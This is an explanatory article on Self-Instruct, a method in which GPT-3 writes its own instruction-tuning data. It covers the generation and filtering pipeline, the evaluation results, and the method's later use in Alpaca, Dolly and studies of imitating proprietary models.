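# Self-Instruct: Generating Instruction Data from GPT-3

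## How Self-Instruct generates training data

Self-Instruct is a method for making a language model write the examples that later train it to follow instructions. Yizhong Wang and six co-authors posted *SELF-INSTRUCT* as a preprint in December 2022 and presented it at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand. OpenAI's GPT-3 used these to produce some 52,000 more instructions, with answers, and the team then trained GPT-3 on the results. They wanted to see how well a model could learn to follow instructions with almost no human-written data, and to give academic researchers a large public dataset at a time when the companies with the best models kept theirs private.

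### Base models and the shortage of instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020, to predict the next word of a text, using a very large collection of writing from the internet and books. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can translate, summarise or answer questions when the preceding text makes such a continuation likely, but a bare request often fails to do so. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contrasts predicting the next word with performing the task that a user wants. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", the model replied with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3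 guesses at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage". On a webpage, the moon landing prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises.

Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. In its simplest form, the model still learns to predict the next word, but each text is now a request followed by a good answer, so an answer becomes the likely continuation. OpenAI did this to GPT-3, in some versions adding a stage that rewarded the outputs human raters preferred, and sold the resulting InstructGPT models as text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. If that is right, the examples need not come from anyone who knows more than the model, and the model might be able to write them itself.

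Paying people to write instruction data was expensive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs for InstructGPT. The written answers covered about 13,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's API (the paid interface through which programs send text to the model) and some from the contractors. OpenAI did not release this data.

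Researchers had mostly built public instruction collections by attaching instructions to existing datasets. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025), a dissertation that restates the Self-Instruct work, compares several of these collections. FLAN had 620 instructions for 62 tasks, and PromptSource had 2,052 for 176. The largest by number of tasks was Super-NaturalInstructions, an earlier project of Wang's, for which 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks. Such tasks lean towards what language researchers study, especially classification, rather than what people ask for at work. Ouyang and colleagues tested the difference by training GPT-3 on two of the public collections. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, human raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to either of the resulting models.

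More examples of the same tasks would not have helped much. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wang found that performance on unseen tasks kept rising with the number of different training tasks, up to the 757 available, but levelled off at 64 examples per task. The rise was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tasks. New tasks are also harder to get from people than new examples, because someone has to think of each task and be able to solve it.

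Self-Instruct uses the same base model to generate the training data and to learn from it. This is a kind of self-training, though most earlier self-training started with a fixed task and a set of unlabelled examples. Distillation, by contrast, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project by Or Honovich and colleagues, generated its data with text-davinci-002, which had already been instruction-tuned. Wang and colleagues used only the largest version of the original GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter "davinci" engine.

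### The seed tasks

Each item in the data has an instruction and one or more instances. An instance is a worked case, consisting of an input and an output. In the paper's notation, task t has an instruction I_t and instances (X_t,i , Y_t,i), and the trained model M should satisfy

M(I_t , X_t,i) = Y_t,i

for every instance i. The input X may be empty. "Write an essay about school safety" is complete as it stands, but the same request could also take the form of a general instruction to write an essay on a topic, with "school safety" as the input. Wang and colleagues allowed both forms so that the data would vary in format.

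The 175 seed tasks have one instance each. Self-Instruct reports that 25 are classification tasks and 150 are not. The seed tasks include sorting a list, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and turning down a job offer by email. The authors and their labmates wrote them without consulting existing datasets or the tasks they later used to test the model. The choice of seeds matters a good deal because GPT-3 gets little other guidance. Coding tasks in the prompt make it more likely to propose coding tasks, and the seed answers show it what a solution should look like.

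### Step 1: continuing a list of tasks

The seed tasks form the initial task pool, from which the program draws examples for each new prompt. A prompt for new instructions opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists eight instructions from the pool as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it stops on its own, reaches a length limit or gets to Task 16, so one call yields at most seven new instructions.

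This format suits a base model because the desired output is a list of similar requests. GPT-3 produced such a list in the moon-landing example, where it should have answered the request.

Six of the eight example instructions come from the human-written seeds and two from GPT-3's own earlier output. Wang and colleagues included the generated pair for diversity. The six seeds presumably also keep the process from drifting, because human-written text makes up three quarters of the examples however large the generated part of the pool becomes. Wang and colleagues also encouraged variety by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model pick words other than the most probable one, and by setting a presence penalty of 2, which lowers the odds of words that have already appeared.

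### Step 2: sorting out the classification tasks

The next step of the pipeline handles classification tasks, whose answers come from a small, limited set of labels, separately from other tasks. GPT-3 therefore first identifies which of the new instructions are classification tasks. The prompt asks whether a task can "be regarded as a classification task with finite output labels", gives a series of seed instructions with the answer Yes or No after each, and ends with the new instruction. Wang and colleagues report using 12 classification and 19 other instructions as examples, but the prompt they print has 7 and 12, respectively.

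In the examples, detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread counts as classification, and so does picking the longest sentence in a paragraph and giving its index. Detecting a stereotype in a sentence and explaining it does not, presumably because the explanation can take any form. Self-Instruct sets the temperature to 0 for this step, which makes GPT-3 return its most probable answer every time.

### Step 3: writing inputs and answers

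For tasks other than classification, Self-Instruct uses an input-first approach. The prompt contains several seed tasks with their inputs and outputs, followed by the new instruction. GPT-3 then writes an input and its output, or only the output if the task needs no input. The prompt also includes a request for more than one example where possible. The seed task on sorting, for instance, has two lists, one of which includes decimals and negative numbers.

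This order worked poorly for classification tasks. When asked for an example of grammar error detection, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so most instances had the same label. A model trained on them could do well by calling every sentence correct, without learning anything about grammar. Wang and colleagues link this imbalance to biases GPT-3 had from its original training.

Self-Instruct addresses this with an output-first approach, in which GPT-3 names the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. One worked example asks whether a customer in a dialogue is satisfied with the service. The input for "Satisfied" is a conversation in which the customer thanks the agent, and the input for "Unsatisfied" is one in which the customer complains about a slow refund. For a grammar task, GPT-3 would choose the label "ungrammatical" before writing the sentence.

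Input-first generation draws the input X given the instruction, and then the label Y given the instruction and X, so the labels are as unbalanced as the inputs. Output-first generation fixes Y and then draws X given the instruction and Y. This evens out the labels, but a label is right only if GPT-3 writes an input that matches it. If GPT-3 is supposed to write a sentence with an error but writes one without, that sentence goes into the data with the wrong label.

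The worked examples in these prompts always come from the same fixed set of seed tasks, which limits how many different instances GPT-3 writes for one instruction. This also prevents wrong answers from serving as examples for later ones, because the instance prompts contain only human-written examples and the list prompt of the first step contains only instructions. A badly phrased instruction can still reappear in a later prompt.

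### Step 4: filtering

The program then discards part of what GPT-3 wrote. The main filter removes near-duplicates by adding a new instruction to the task pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much two texts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin's 2004 paper *ROUGE* introduced it for grading automatic summaries against human ones.

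The score rests on the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let the first text have m words and the second n. Then

recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. The released code uses this F-measure with equal weights, β = 1, and the formula reduces to

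F = 2 × LCS / (m + n).

Suppose the pool contains the seven-word instruction "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 proposes three others.

| New instruction (invented) | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a short story about the sea | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | rejected |
| Compose a brief verse on the ocean | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | passes |
| Write a short poem about the sea in which every line begins with the name of a fish | 18 | 7 | 0.56 | passes |

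The filter rejects the first proposal because it shares six of seven words with an instruction already in the pool, even though it asks for a story instead of a poem. The second proposal asks for the same thing as the existing instruction but passes because the two share only the words "a" and "the". ROUGE-L compares wording, so the filter can reject a new task or accept a duplicate.

The third proposal shows why the choice of F-measure matters. In the summarisation contests for which Lin developed the score, the organisers set β so high that only recall counted. With that setting, the third proposal would score 1 because it contains the whole existing instruction, and the filter would reject every elaboration of a short task. The balanced version also counts the eleven additional words, which lower the score.

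The remaining filters are simpler. One drops instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since a text-only model cannot process or produce images. This rule would also drop an instruction about graph theory. Among the instances, the program removes exact duplicates and those with the same input but different outputs. It also discards malformed text, such as instructions that are too long or too short and outputs that repeat the input. The tasks that pass are added to the task pool, and the cycle repeats with more generated instructions to draw on.

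None of these rules tests whether an answer is correct. According to Self-Instruct's own notes on the released data, as copied on ecosyste.ms, 46% of the examples may have problems.

### The resulting dataset

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, or about 1.6 instances per instruction. Of the instructions, 11,584 (22%) were classification tasks, compared with 14% of the seeds. The input was empty in 35,878 instances, about 44% of the total.

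The texts are short. Instructions average 15.9 words, inputs 12.7 where there is one, and outputs 18.9. This is partly because Self-Instruct capped each call for instances at 300 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), which several instances might have to share.

The dataset cost Wang and colleagues around $600 in API fees, or little more than one cent per instruction. At OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, $600 pays for about 30 million tokens. Judging by the average lengths, the finished dataset has roughly 3 million words, so most of the money must have gone on the examples repeated in every prompt and on output that the filters removed.

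Some of the instructions are very different from the usual research tasks. GPT-3 generated instructions to write a letter from the perspective of a cat, find the emoji closest to a given one, and describe a favourite video game using only verbs. Its output for *The Legend of Zelda* was "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat".

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to extract each instruction's main verb and direct object, such as "write" and "essay". They then plotted the 20 most common verbs with the four most common objects of each. These pairs cover only 14% of the dataset, but that figure overstates the variety because the parser found a verb and direct object in just 26,559 instructions, about half. The count left out most questions, as well as sentences such as "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not."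 Among the instructions it included, the plotted pairs account for more than a quarter.

Self-Instruct also reports the highest ROUGE-L score between each generated instruction and any of the 175 seeds, and finds many instructions with little overlap. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was not copying the seeds word for word, but weaker evidence that it produced new kinds of task, because the duplicate filter had already removed everything that scored 0.7 or more on the same measure. Neither this comparison nor the verb-object analysis detects paraphrases. "Compose a brief verse on the ocean" would count as more diverse than a seed that read "Write a short poem about the sea", because it has a different verb and object and few words in common.

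## What happened when GPT-3 was trained on its own output

### The training run

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same "davinci" engine that had generated the data. They joined each instruction and its input into a prompt and trained GPT-3 to generate the output. The training file they released also includes a small amount of human-written data, the 175 seed tasks.

For a prompt x and an output made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training minimises the loss

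L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the output, given the prompt and the output so far. OpenAI's service could add a second term for predicting the prompt, but the team set its weight to zero because this worked better, so GPT-3 was trained to predict only the output.

Self-Instruct varied the layout of the prompts so that the model would handle different formats. Some prompts began with "Task:", some had "Input:" before the input or "Output:" at the end, and the number of line breaks differed.

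Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 for only two epochs, or passes through the data, to avoid overfitting. Training cost $338, which brought the total for generating the data and training on it to less than $1,000. The team had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning API because OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters. They could not see which parameters the API updated or what optimiser it used, which makes the training hard to reproduce elsewhere. But they trained their comparison models through the same API with the same settings, so differences between those models should come from the data.

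### Scores on unseen research tasks

The first experiment used 119 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 instances of each. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which introduced the collection, had set these tasks aside for testing. They include deciding whether one sentence follows from another, completing word analogies and tagging keywords. The team gave the models only the definition of each task, without worked examples, and compared their answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L, here multiplied by 100.

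For comparison, the team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two human-made collections, the PromptSource data used to train T0 (a public instruction-tuned model) and the training portion of Super-NaturalInstructions. They sampled 50,000 instances from each, covering all the instructions.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, untuned | 11 billion | 25.7 |
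| T0 | 11 billion | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 175 billion | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 175 billion | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 175 billion | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 175 billion | 51.6 |

Training GPT-3 on its own output raised its score by 33.1 points, to within a point of text-davinci-001. Wang and colleagues chose that model for comparison because OpenAI's method for making it was the most similar to theirs: supervised training, though with some human-written answers. OpenAI trained its later models with more data, such as code and recent customer requests, or with other algorithms, such as reinforcement learning. The test tasks were public by then, so they were probably in the later models' training data. They may also have been in text-davinci-001's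 training data, which OpenAI kept private.

The two models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored highest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the similar style and format of the training and test instructions. Adding the Self-Instruct data still raised the score by 2.1 points. With one score per model and no error ranges, it is hard to tell how meaningful such a small difference is, but the generated data did not lower the score on this test.

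### How much of the gain came from learning to stop

The 33-point gain depends on GPT-3's very low starting score. T5-LM, a base model from Google with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored almost four times as high. According to *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a program that just copies the input scores 14.2 on these tasks, twice GPT-3's score.

When Wang and colleagues looked at GPT-3's answers, they found that it usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not know when to stop. They had set no specific stop sequence (a string that makes the API cut off the output) and allowed up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. ROUGE-L penalises this heavily. If the right answer is one word and the model gives it but then continues to 750 words, the score is

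2 × 1 / (750 + 1) = 0.003

or 0.3 on the scale of the table. A perfect 20-word answer with the same problem would score about 5. A model could thus solve every task and still do no better than GPT-3 did.

Fine-tuning teaches a model where answers end, because every training example has an end. OpenAI's guide, as quoted in the forum thread *Fine tuning success stories*, advised users to mark the end of each training answer with a fixed stop sequence. The outputs in the Self-Instruct dataset were also short, so part of the 33 points may come from learning to answer briefly and stop. This is an inference from the published figures, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect separately.

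Another result also suggests that untuned GPT-3 could already do much of what the tasks required. *Super-NaturalInstructions* had tested GPT-3 and text-davinci-001 on the same 119 tasks with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored 45.0 and 52.1, a gap of 7 points instead of the 34 without worked examples. That test used only 20 instances per task and a limit of 128 tokens, and worked examples help a model understand the task as well as the format. But GPT-3 could not have reached 45.0 without often giving a suitable answer of about the right length.

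Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined the role of format more directly. They trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions. Before training, only 27% of its answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. Training on one instance per task raised this to 97%, and the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random gave 42.6%, so the improvement could have come from learning the answer format rather than from greater ability at the tasks. Restricting T0 to the permitted labels on classification tasks, without further training, raised its overall ROUGE-L score from 32.3 to 40.7.

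Stopping at the right point also matters when answers aren't scored with ROUGE-L. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the word probabilities of the base model Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repetition, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 fixed tokens. In comparisons judged by another language model, the base model beat an instruction-tuned version of itself 2.4% of the time without the rules and 24.4% of the time with them. Removing the rule about ending lowered the win rate to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. Two of the three rules address the faults that Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-3, repetition and failure to stop.

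This casts little doubt on the comparisons with text-davinci-001 and with GPT-3 trained on T0 data, since those models had also learned what an answer looks like. But the 33 points are a poor measure of how much better GPT-3 became at the tasks themselves. Cutting off the untuned model's output after its first answer would have given a fairer baseline.

ROUGE-L has remained the measure for this test, partly so that results can be compared. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which proposes a successor to Self-Instruct that uses reinforcement learning, reports only ROUGE-L on the 119 tasks because Self-Instruct did.

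### Human ratings on practical requests

Since research tasks differ from what most people want from a language model, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on a user-oriented test set. Some of them came up with areas where a model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 instructions with one example each. The answers could take many forms, including bulleted lists, tables, equations and code.

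Two of these authors rated the responses. A meant a valid and satisfying response, B an acceptable one with minor errors, C a relevant one with significant errors, and D an irrelevant or invalid one. The Self-Instruct model got an A for its tips on staying calm during a class presentation. It got a C for a blog outline with an introduction, a list of gift ideas and a conclusion. It got a D when it was told to write a ticket for onboarding a new employee and instead wrote an email asking the manager how onboarding worked.

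| Model | A | B | C | D | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 30% |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 64% |
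| text-davinci-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 69% |
| text-davinci-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88% |

If responses rated A or B count as valid, the Self-Instruct model was 5 percentage points, or 12 responses, behind text-davinci-001. If the 252 instructions were a random sample of practical requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the two models could be equally good or well over 5 points apart. The Self-Instruct model's lead over the models trained on T0 data and Super-NaturalInstructions and its gap behind text-davinci-002 and 003 are all much too large to be noise.

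Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data raised the ROUGE-L score on research tasks by almost 12 points in the first experiment, but here it lowered the share of valid responses to practical requests from 64% to 54%. Learning the style of the research tasks evidently made the model worse at practical requests.

The raters had a stake in the result because they had developed both the method and the test, and the published figures come from only one rater. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary crowdworkers could not have judged tasks such as translating first-order logic into English. To limit bias, they showed the responses to each instruction in random order, without model names, next to a reference answer. The raters agreed on standards beforehand, then worked separately. The second rater's scores showed the same trends.

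Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was just under 0.6 for the four grades and 0.75 for the simpler judgment of whether a response was acceptable. The rank correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.81. These figures make careless or arbitrary rating unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against bias, because the two raters were co-authors who could share the same preferences, and a rater who has read many responses from one model may recognise its style.

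Failure to stop also affected these ratings. One instruction asked for the rest of the saying that begins "two things are infinite". A response of "the universe and human stupidity" got a B, while another with the same words, followed by a line that repeated over and over, got a C. But this can explain only part of GPT-3's poor result, so the training did more than shorten its answers to practical requests. Even if all 64 of its C responses were good answers that ran on too long, only 26% of its responses would have been valid, compared with 64% after training, because 187 others were irrelevant or invalid.

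### How many instructions the model needed

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes from the Self-Instruct dataset and had the responses to the user-oriented test set rated in the same way. The model trained on the smallest set, which contained only the 175 seed tasks, got an A for 31.0% of its responses, compared with none for untuned GPT-3 and 44.4% for the model trained on the full dataset. Most of the improvement in top-rated responses came with the 175 human-written examples, and the 52,000 generated instructions added about 13 percentage points.

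Training on the seed tasks alone also worked about as well as training on 50,000 instances from Super-NaturalInstructions, after which 29% of responses earned an A. The seed tasks had the advantage of coming from the same research group as the test. The average ROUGE-L overlap between a seed instruction and its closest match was 0.34 in the user-oriented test set and 0.21 in Super-NaturalInstructions. The seeds and the user-oriented set shared only one instruction, "answer the following question", and the questions themselves were different.

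Performance on the user-oriented set nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, but on Super-NaturalInstructions it did so after only a few hundred. Wang and colleagues suggest that more generated tasks bring little benefit on Super-NaturalInstructions because they are unlike typical research tasks. This fits their earlier finding that adding human-written research tasks did keep improving performance there. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that a few hundred examples are enough to learn the form of an answer, and that ROUGE-L scores on short research tasks depend mostly on that form.

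The early levelling-off supports OpenAI's suggestion that instruction tuning mainly unlocks existing abilities. A general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model acquires its capabilities during its original training and needs little data to learn to use them in response to instructions. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how much data is best.

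Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 answers without their instructions. The model won 43% of comparisons with a normally instruction-tuned one, where 50% would mean equal quality. Its training data didn't show which instruction each answer belonged to, so it must have learned to connect the two before this training. The base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer for an instruction than to the answer for a different one about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model.

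*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gives evidence that instruction tuning can leave a model too dependent on the form of its answers. In an experiment with base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families, blocking certain tokens made the tuned models' responses 17% to 48% worse but had small and inconsistent effects on the base models. The paper attributes this to a narrow set of response templates learned in tuning.

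Form probably doesn't explain all of the gain, though. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a later model trained on Self-Instruct-style data from text-davinci-003. When they removed the task definition from tasks that required free text and left only a worked example, Alpaca's ROUGE-L score fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so the model was using the definition's content. Performance on the user-oriented set also kept improving up to 16,000 instructions, which suggests that variety helps when the requests are varied.

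The later plateau may reflect the limits of what GPT-3 could write. Hewitt and colleagues observe that large instruction datasets tend to work better than small ones when they contain material that is rare in a model's original training data, such as step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3 was unlikely to produce much of that by imitating 175 short examples, and another 36,000 instructions from the same source added more of its usual tasks and errors. Improving the answers to the existing instructions helped more. When Wang and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from text-davinci-003, the share of A ratings rose by 10 percentage points.

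## How the method became a template for imitating proprietary models

### From self-training to distillation

Wang and colleagues took the first step towards imitation in the Self-Instruct paper itself, when they replaced the outputs in their dataset with ones from text-davinci-003. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new outputs earned A ratings on about 54% of the user-oriented test set, 10 points more than with the original outputs. This was roughly level with text-davinci-001 (51%) but far behind text-davinci-003 (76%). The team called this a distillation of text-davinci-003 and suggested that others use the pipeline to generate tasks, then get better answers from human experts or a stronger model.

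Self-Instruct's main result came from training GPT-3 on data it had written itself. As Wang and colleagues put it, "the source and target of distillation are the same". *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists Self-Instruct with later projects that trained a weak model on the outputs of a stronger one. That description fits only Self-Instruct's experiment with text-davinci-003.

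*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the same month as Self-Instruct, used an instruction-tuned generator from the start. It needed even less human writing, just 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers divided these into five sets of three and repeatedly had text-davinci-002 add a fourth example to a set. The model first wrote an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, with high randomness to encourage variety. It then wrote the output by choosing the most probable token at each step, which favours accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples, and automatic rephrasing of the instructions brought the total to 240,670.

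The better generator produced only slightly cleaner data. Honovich and colleagues judged 56.5% of 200 examples correct, while Wang and colleagues had found 54% of theirs fully valid in a similar check. The examples still worked well for training an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. Compared with the same model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 18 points higher on BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 16 points higher on LMentry, a test of simple language tasks. In this project, the model being trained was much smaller than the one that wrote the data, and the two came from different companies.

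### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford made the recipe famous with *Alpaca*, which they announced in March 2023. They started from the 175 seed tasks, generated 52,000 examples with text-davinci-003 and used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, the smallest of a family of base models that Meta had just released to researchers.

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | GPT-3 ("davinci") | text-davinci-003 |
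| New instructions per request | up to 7 | about 20 |
| Classification tasks | handled separately | handled like other tasks |
| Instances per instruction | 1.6 on average | 1 |
| Cost of the data | about $600 | under $500 |
| Model trained | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
| Cost of training | $338 | under $100 |

Most of the changes to the pipeline depended on the new generator, text-davinci-003, which could follow direct instructions, whereas a base model needed a list to continue. According to the project's code repository, Stanford Alpaca, the team therefore wrote a new prompt that stated the task requirements explicitly. The prompt still included some seed tasks as examples.

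Asking for 20 instructions at once saved money because OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the response, so the Alpaca team paid for the same requirements and examples fewer times. The repository describes the cost as "much lower" than Self-Instruct's, but the published totals are fairly close. Since Self-Instruct also produced more instances, Alpaca may have cost more per instance.

The Stanford team also stopped distinguishing classification from other tasks. This removed a prompt and a processing step, but it also removed the output-first approach that Wang and colleagues had introduced to keep labels balanced. The team generated only one instance per instruction, which was probably less of a loss because Wang had earlier found that new tasks help more than further examples of the same ones.

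Training took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the whole project cost less than $600 in computing and API fees. Researchers could run and study the resulting model on their own machines, which they could not do with GPT-3.

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

Alpaca's five student authors compared its responses with those of text-davinci-003 on the inputs from the user-oriented test set, without knowing which model had written each response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that this surprised them, given the small model and modest amount of data.

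With 179 decided comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 58%. The test set has 252 instructions, and the team did not say what happened to the other 73. They also trained only one model of each size, so they did not know how much the result would vary between training runs, as Alpaca's *Model card* acknowledges.

The test may also have favoured Alpaca, because the seed tasks behind its training data came from the same research group as the test. The Stanford students were judging their own model, although hiding the models' names reduced the risk of bias.

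The Self-Instruct experiment with the same teacher is another reason for caution, because GPT-3 remained about 22 points behind text-davinci-003 in A ratings after training on its answers, despite having 25 times as many parameters as Alpaca. The two results are not directly comparable, since Alpaca was built on LLaMA, a newer base model, and was trained on instructions as well as answers written by text-davinci-003. But raters who choose the better of two responses may also overlook errors they would catch when grading each one against a standard.

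Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974. They described their evaluation as preliminary and put a demo online so that others could look for failures. They later took the demo down because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

### Why the recipe spread

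Anyone with access to a company's API could now collect training data from its best model, without seeing the model's parameters or its own training data. Wang and colleagues had published their seed tasks and code, and Stanford added its own code and all 52,000 examples. Outsiders had lacked a good base model they could train themselves until LLaMA came out, only weeks before Alpaca.

The model's small size added to its appeal. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that LLaMA 7B could be compressed to 4 gigabytes, small enough for ordinary computers. He cautioned that Stanford had probably tested the uncompressed version, which was more than three times as large. By May 2026, Alpaca's repository had over 30,000 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

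Other developers soon replaced individual parts of the recipe. At the software company Databricks, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) changed the base model. They reported in *Hello Dolly* that training an older model with 6 billion parameters for 30 minutes on a single machine gave it "ChatGPT-like" behaviour. They concluded that following instructions did not seem to require the latest or largest models. This fits the evidence that a base model can learn the form of an answer from relatively little data.

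Code Alpaca changed the kind of task by requiring in its prompt, as reproduced by newfacade in *Code Alpaca*, that "All tasks should be coding or programming related." Another dataset kept Alpaca's prompts but used answers from OpenAI's more capable GPT-4, according to thedevastator in *GPT-4 Instruction Following Dataset*.

### The problem with OpenAI's terms

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Meta's licence for LLaMA did not allow it, the team had not developed adequate safety measures, and OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using the outputs of text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. A developer could avoid the first restriction by choosing another base model and could work on the safety measures, but the third restriction came with the training data, which text-davinci-003 had generated.

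Databricks had this problem with Dolly. The base model was GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released openly in 2021, but the training data was the Alpaca dataset. Willison, in *Hello Dolly*, called it a shame that Databricks had reused this "license-encumbered" material and expected someone to produce a free alternative soon.

Databricks said in its announcement of Dolly 2.0, reposted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*, that the most common question about the first version was whether people could use it commercially. Because of OpenAI's terms, the answer was "probably not!" Databricks therefore had more than 5,000 employees write 15,000 pairs of instructions and responses in March and April 2023, and released them under a licence that permitted commercial use. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told VentureBeat in *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0* that "the whole community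 has been tiptoeing around this".

Databricks had returned to human-written data, which Self-Instruct was meant to replace. It could do this because, unlike most academic groups, it had thousands of employees to ask. Generating data with a proprietary model saved money but restricted what anyone could do with the result.

It was uncertain whether a court would enforce such terms, and VentureBeat described the situation as a legal grey area. Terms of use bind the customer who accepts them, but it was less clear whether they applied to someone who had only downloaded a published dataset. This uncertainty was enough to deter businesses.

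### What the imitators had learned

Alpaca and similar models led many in the technology industry to believe that companies with proprietary models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested this belief in 2023 by building imitations of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had shared online.

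In the first evaluation, about 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

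The imitation models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The imitations also adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone, which made their mistakes hard to spot. When asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, one gave a well-organised comparison that was completely wrong. Crowdworkers who lacked expertise in the subject or time to check could easily prefer such an answer.

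The same study found a case in which imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge based on Wikipedia. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the pairs and asked for similar but distinct ones, until they had 6,000 new examples. This is Self-Instruct on a small scale, limited to one kind of task and with a stronger model as the generator.

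| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

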